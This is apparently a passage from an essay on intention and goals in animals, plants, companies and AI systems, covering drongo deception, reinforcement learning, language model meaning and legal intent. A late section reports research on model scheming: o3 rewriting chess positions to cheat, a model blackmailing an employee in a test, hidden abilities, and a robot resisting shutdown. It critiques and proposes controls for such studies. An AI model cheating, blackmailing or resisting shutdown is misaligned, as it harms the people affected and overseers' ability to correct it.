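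The simplest explanation is that the caller responds to how its companions behave. A chimpanzee that knows about the snake peers at it, keeps its distance or calls, while one that doesn't know walks calmly towards it. The researchers often have to rely on such signs too. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* counted a companion as safe if it had shown awareness of the snake, for example by walking upright towards it or searching the area, or if it was up a tree or more than ten metres away. A caller could use the same signs, calling whenever a companion walks calmly near a snake, without any idea of what that companion knows.

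Callers might be responding only to how their companions move, which can be ruled out if the companions are hidden. Crockford and colleagues later played either alert hoos or rest hoos from a hidden speaker to chimpanzees that were about to find a model snake. Alert hoos simulated a nearby group member who knew about the danger, and rest hoos simulated one who seemed not to. Chimpanzees that had heard rest hoos gave more warnings when they reached the snake.

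This is the best evidence for the second order among the signals considered here, but it would also fit another simple rule, that a chimpanzee calls less if somebody has already given the alarm. We could test that by making a companion's knowledge out of date. Suppose a companion sees the snake, gives the alarm and leaves, and the snake then moves to the path by which the companion will return. A chimpanzee that thinks about what its companion knows should warn it again, even though the companion has already given the alarm.

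A caller's past experience can also confuse the results. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, point out that earlier studies used natural dangers, so researchers couldn't control for what the chimpanzees had already learned about them. The team instead tested nine adult males in the Budongo Forest with an unusually large spider. Four met the spider twice alone, and five met it first alone and then with companions. Comparing the two groups can separate the effect of company from that of meeting the spider a second time, though nine chimpanzees are too few to settle much.

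### Drongos that change their alarm

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when there is no predator. Meerkats run for cover, and the drongo takes the food they leave behind. Birch counts this as deception whether or not the drongo intends to make the meerkats believe something false. The trick should eventually stop working, because animals that hear too many false alarms learn to ignore them.

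Tom Flower and his colleagues reported in 2014 how drongos in the Kalahari get round this. Drongos give their own alarm calls and can also imitate those of many other species. When a false alarm failed and a drongo tried again with the same victim, it often switched to a different call, and it was more likely to succeed if it did. The researchers also played alarm calls to pied babblers, which drongos often rob. The babblers responded less and less to a repeated call, but a change of call restored their response.

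The drongo could get the same results by repeating whatever worked last time and changing whatever didn't, without realising that its victim no longer believes it. Animals learn this way in many experiments, with levers and buttons as well as with each other.

One way to choose between these explanations is to change the victim. Suppose a drongo's call fails with one babbler, and the drongo then finds another that has heard none of its false alarms. A drongo that merely drops calls that fail will switch to a different call, while one that thinks about what its victims believe has no reason to. Another test is to watch the drongo when a victim has just had a clear view of the sky and ground and can tell that there is no predator. A drongo with second-order intentions might wait, even if its calls had never failed in such conditions before.

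We can test for the first order much as Dickinson and Adams tested their rats. If experimenters fed a drongo mealworms until it no longer wanted them, it should give fewer false alarms to babblers eating mealworms, but just as many to babblers that have caught something else. If it gave equal numbers to both, the sight of a babbler with food would probably be triggering the call, whatever the drongo wanted.

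## Plants, groups and trained machines

The tests for plovers and drongos compare what an animal does when its behaviour works with what it does when the behaviour fails. The tests don't require a brain, so we can also apply them to plants, companies and computer programs.

### Plants and companies

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light. On Neander's account, the bending has a function because it helped earlier seedlings get enough light to grow. But seedlings respond mainly to blue light, so they will bend towards a blue lamp that is too dim for them to grow under, and hardly at all towards a red lamp that is bright enough. Similarly, Hershberger's chicks kept chasing a food bowl that moved away from them.

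Dretske thought that plants don't act, because they don't learn. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (*Croatian Journal of Philosophy*, 2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin recalls Dretske's example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but it would be odd to say that a thought about the season controls the colour change.

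Some botanists think plants do more than this. In 2006 a group of them proposed a field called "plant neurobiology", and the next year 36 other scientists objected that plants have no neurons or brains. Part of the dispute is about learning. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings had learned to grow towards a draught of air that had previously come with light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and found no such learning. If peas could learn this, Dretske's reason for excluding plants would not apply to them.

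A company has no brain of its own either, but its members do. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can nevertheless be an agent, with beliefs and aims that we can't read off from those of its members. Suppose that three directors agree to threaten a supplier only if the supplier has broken the contract, a threat would work, and the company can afford to lose the supplier:

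| Director | Contract broken? | Would a threat work? | Can afford the loss? | Threaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each question separately and let the answers decide, the company will send a threat that none of them supports. Only three people are involved, and each intends to follow the voting rule, but none of them accepts all three reasons for the threat. So it seems fair to say that the company intends to frighten the supplier, even if selection has never favoured companies that do so.

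### Learning to label and learning to win

Engineers train an AI system by choosing a signal that scores its outputs. A procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the system, called weights, until the scores improve. The engineers choose what to reward but don't write down the behaviour that results, so the system falls somewhere between a toaster, whose builder plans each part, and an animal, which nobody plans.

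If learning can give things functions, as Papineau and Dretske thought, training probably can too, since it keeps weights because of their effects. Butlin asks when a system also has a *goal*, since a heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything.

Butlin's example of a system without goals is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels. The training procedure then adjusts its weights to make the correct label more likely. Some pattern inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and AlexNet learns to answer "panda" partly because of this correlation. It therefore seems to meet Dretske's conditions for action, just like a bird that has learned to eat red pellets. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

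In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, nobody gives the system the correct answer. After each action it receives only a number, the reward, and its action affects which situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, with the score as its reward. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it estimates how much reward it can expect from then on. Call this estimate Q(*s*, *a*). After acting, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of

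R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program playing a game can either pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door. Going through the door earns nothing, but behind it is a chest worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the program has learned the chest's value but still estimates the door's at 0, the correction for the door is based on 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the door rises towards 9, and once it passes 1 the program chooses the door over the coin.

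Butlin thinks the program has a goal because it learned to choose the door because of what the door leads to. AlexNet's answers never affect which picture comes next, so it could not have learned to give an answer because of what the answer leads to.

It follows that two programs could behave identically although only one of them has goals. Engineers could train a second program to copy the player by showing it situations together with the right moves. Butlin says the copy would have no goals, because nothing in its training depended on where the moves led. He similarly accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. If both programs went on learning in their own ways, their behaviour would differ once somebody moved the chest, since the copy would need someone to show it the new moves. But Butlin thinks the player keeps its goals even after engineers stop its learning, and then the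 two programs might not differ in anything they could do.

Butlin adds that he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit. The game-playing program would fail a test like the one Dickinson and Adams gave to rats. If it started a few times in the room behind the door and found the chest empty, its estimate for opening the chest would fall, but its estimate for the door would stay near 9. The next time it played, it would still go through the door, as a rat with long training goes on pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Other reinforcement learners store what each action leads to and look ahead before choosing. A program of that kind would stop using the door at once, and so would pass the test. Butlin counts both programs as having goals.

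### What a language model's answers are for

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, begins its training by predicting text. It receives part of a passage, assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and then receives the actual next token. Butlin holds that a model with only this training has no goals, because its predictions don't affect which text it receives next.

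A language model may still have a function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that names Warsaw as the capital is then wrong about Poland, though it correctly predicts what people write. If the model was shaped only by how well it predicted text, then its function is to predict text, and it has made no mistake in naming Warsaw.

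Developers usually then train a model with human feedback. People compare its answers, often by how helpful and honest they are, and a second program learns to predict these judgments. The second program's scores are the reward for reinforcement learning, in which false answers tend to disappear because they are false. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of answering truthfully, so that "Warsaw" would now be a mistake.

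Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and argue that feedback can add a further function of producing true statements. The model can have this function without being accurate, just as most of the vervets' eagle calls could be false. They also argue that training on pictures is not enough to give a model the function of representing the world correctly. CLIP, a program trained only to match images with captions, lacks that function even though its training included images.

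Both accounts face the difficulty that people can reward only what they believe. If most of the judges thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". We could say that the model's function is to tell the truth and that training sometimes goes wrong, or that its function is to give answers that judges approve of. This is like the dispute about whether the frog's signal means food or small dark things. If a function is the most immediate useful effect, approval seems the better candidate, and a model that flattered its users would be doing what it is supposed to do.

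Feedback might also give a model goals by Butlin's standard. The model generates each token of an answer based on the tokens before it, so a reward for the whole answer can reinforce early tokens because of what they lead to.

We could also ask whether anything inside the model is about Poland, or only about the word "Poland". Researchers found that some models name a country's capital partly by adding a fixed list of numbers to their inner state. When the researchers added the same list while a model was dealing with China, it tended towards "Beijing", though in 37 per cent of cases the change had no effect. Williams points out that the model could be relying on which words occur together rather than on which city is the capital of which country. He suggests altering the inner states to match either real geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the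 answers.

### Whether the answers mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' answers mean nothing, because words get their meaning partly from speakers' intentions and the models don't have the right ones. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes the animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, yet what she said still seems false, so her intention must have determined its meaning.

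They extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else. "Boot" is footwear in Canada and can be part of a car in Britain, so which English Sita is speaking also depends on her intentions. Her intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that her idea of the animal, not of the equipment, explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that a model lacks even such implicit intentions. It works on numbers that stand for tokens, and the same kind of program can work on proteins or brain scans. The token for "bat" also starts out as the same list of numbers whichever sort of bat the text is about. That is true, but later steps combine this list with those for the surrounding words, so a bat in a cave and a bat at a cricket match soon have different lists. Their more general objection is that any set of such lists could stand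 for indefinitely many things.

That objection would be decisive only if a speaker's intention were the only thing that could narrow down the possibilities. Millikan narrows them down by function, so on her theory a beaver's splash means danger even if the beaver intends nothing by it. But human words may be different from splashes. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a model's words have their usual meanings because the model learned them from a community that used them meaningfully, just as someone can refer to the mathematician Peano after reading one false sentence about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from other people, but it doesn't refer to the emperor when he uses it for the aardvark, because he doesn't intend to use it as they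 did.

The aardvark example shows that an intention can change what a name refers to, but not that a name needs a new intention each time it is used to keep its reference. So it seems possible that a model's words could have meanings without the model intending anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's use of Millikan's theory to argue that models' words are meaningful, and points out that even if the argument is right, it gives us no reason to attribute mental states to the models.

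Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea to answer the problem that Swampman may raise for applying Millikan's theory to language models, which have no evolutionary past. Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states would represent nothing definite at first, but thinks that they would come to do so as he learned from his successes and failures. A trained model has already been through a similar process, which makes it less like Swampman, and copying its weights to another computer doesn't produce an accidental duplicate as in Swampman's case.

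Landau and Keren are more doubtful about another argument for machine representation. As models improve, different models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and some researchers infer that they are all coming to represent one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that similar patterns don't determine what the patterns are about, just as Joan's inner state doesn't determine whether it means "cat" or "cat or small fox". They also cite a 2026 study which found that larger models are more likely to resemble each other by chance, and that much of the agreement disappeared after correcting for this.

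An account of representation need not appeal to a system's history. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a system's inner state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable under varied conditions, and the state itself plays a part in the mechanism. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory, but doesn't represent the ink for someone who only uses the map to find the way. Swampman could meet these conditions immediately. Yetman leaves open whether a model that meets them has beliefs.

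### A definition of intention for machines

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to machines. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

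In their main example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose that the garage is worth 30 to him and the insurer pays 100, so burning it leaves him 70 better off. These numbers are invented. We can now ask what would make leaving the garage alone just as good:

| What would happen even without a fire | Value to Bob of no fire | Value to Bob of the fire | Did he intend it? |
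|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the insurance money | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | 70 | No |

Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if the agent's decision can influence it and it influences the agent's utility, which measures how good things are for the agent. When Bob lights a fire for the insurance money, the money meets both conditions. His decision also affects the car, but the car makes no difference to his utility. A fall in house prices might matter to him, but he can't cause it by lighting a fire.

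Under this definition, intention depends on the world as the agent believes it to be. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An agent can also intend the steps towards its goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on. If the coffee were sure to arrive anyway, it would have no reason to resist.

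Many acts have several motives. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, though none of these alone would have been enough. Under a refined version of the definition, the intended outcomes are therefore the smallest set that, if they happened anyway, would together make not giving just as good. Alice intends all three outcomes, but not the charity's newsletter, which is a side effect.

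Courts sometimes hold people responsible for side effects. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), whose criteria Ward and colleagues build on, distinguishes direct intent from oblique intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Bob knew that the fire would destroy the car, so he obliquely intended its destruction.

The definition makes the question about the angry father precise, since we can ask whether he would still shout if his son were certain to obey a quiet request. But it assumes an agent with a utility. If we said that a seedling gains utility from blue light, the definition would imply that the seedling intends to get some. The definition is most useful once we have another reason, such as Butlin's or Bennett's, to think that a system has aims.

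### Apes, chess programs and scheming

Researchers have reported that language models sometimes *scheme*, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which her teachers took as a new phrase. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, most of them repeated requests for an orange.

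Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on scheming up to mid-2025 made some of the same mistakes. They criticise it for relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions, lacking a theory of what would count as scheming, and using words such as "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper. In a study of whether models hide their abilities, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In a chess study, researchers counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, though they might just have been bad moves. But Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's model o3 did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the pieces' positions in 74 per cent of its games.

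One reply is that controls matter less when the purpose is to find failures. If a company says that its model never blackmails anyone, a single case refutes the claim. This is a good answer for testers, but we can't learn from one case how often a model will blackmail people, or why.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model with an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anybody. A model can take on many roles, so they are right that we can predict little about its behaviour outside a story from a threat it makes within one. But unlike an actor on stage, a model with access to e-mail can send a real threat. If it does so only when the threat would serve its assigned goal, its role gives it an aim for as long as it plays the role.

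Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour is a means to its goal without deciding whether the model has a mind. In one experiment, a model playing an office assistant blackmailed an employee after learning of the employee's affair from an e-mail. Researchers could rerun the scenario with one change, so that the model's goal is safe whatever it does. If the blackmail stops, it was a means to the goal by Ward and colleagues' definition. If it happens as often as before, the model may be completing a story in which somebody finds a guilty secret.

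### Intent in law

Courts have long had to decide what people intended without being able to look into their minds. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for deciding which promises bind people, whom to blame, and who should bear a risk, and was never simply a report of someone's mental state. So the law can treat what an AI system does as intentional for a given purpose without deciding whether the system has intentions.

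In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. American law also recognises contracts that "electronic agents" make with no person reviewing them at the time. The intent comes from the decision to use the program for making contracts. Criminal law distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, but courts usually infer these from conduct. Courts can also convict a company.

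Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies responsible for it, as the law already holds employers responsible for much of what their employees do. They don't want to make the systems legal persons. A company would be bound by a deal its program made, even if nobody there foresaw the terms. Someone who released a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm could be guilty of recklessness.

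This seems sensible for contracts and compensation, where the main question is who should bear the loss. It is harder to apply to crimes that require a purpose. If a program lies to a customer and nobody at the company wanted it to, attributing the lie to the company doesn't show that anyone there meant to deceive. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and note that the law can apply a standard of reasonable behaviour to those it cannot credit with an intention. A court could then ask whether the company took reasonable care in training and testing the program, without needing to know what, if anything, the program was trying to do.
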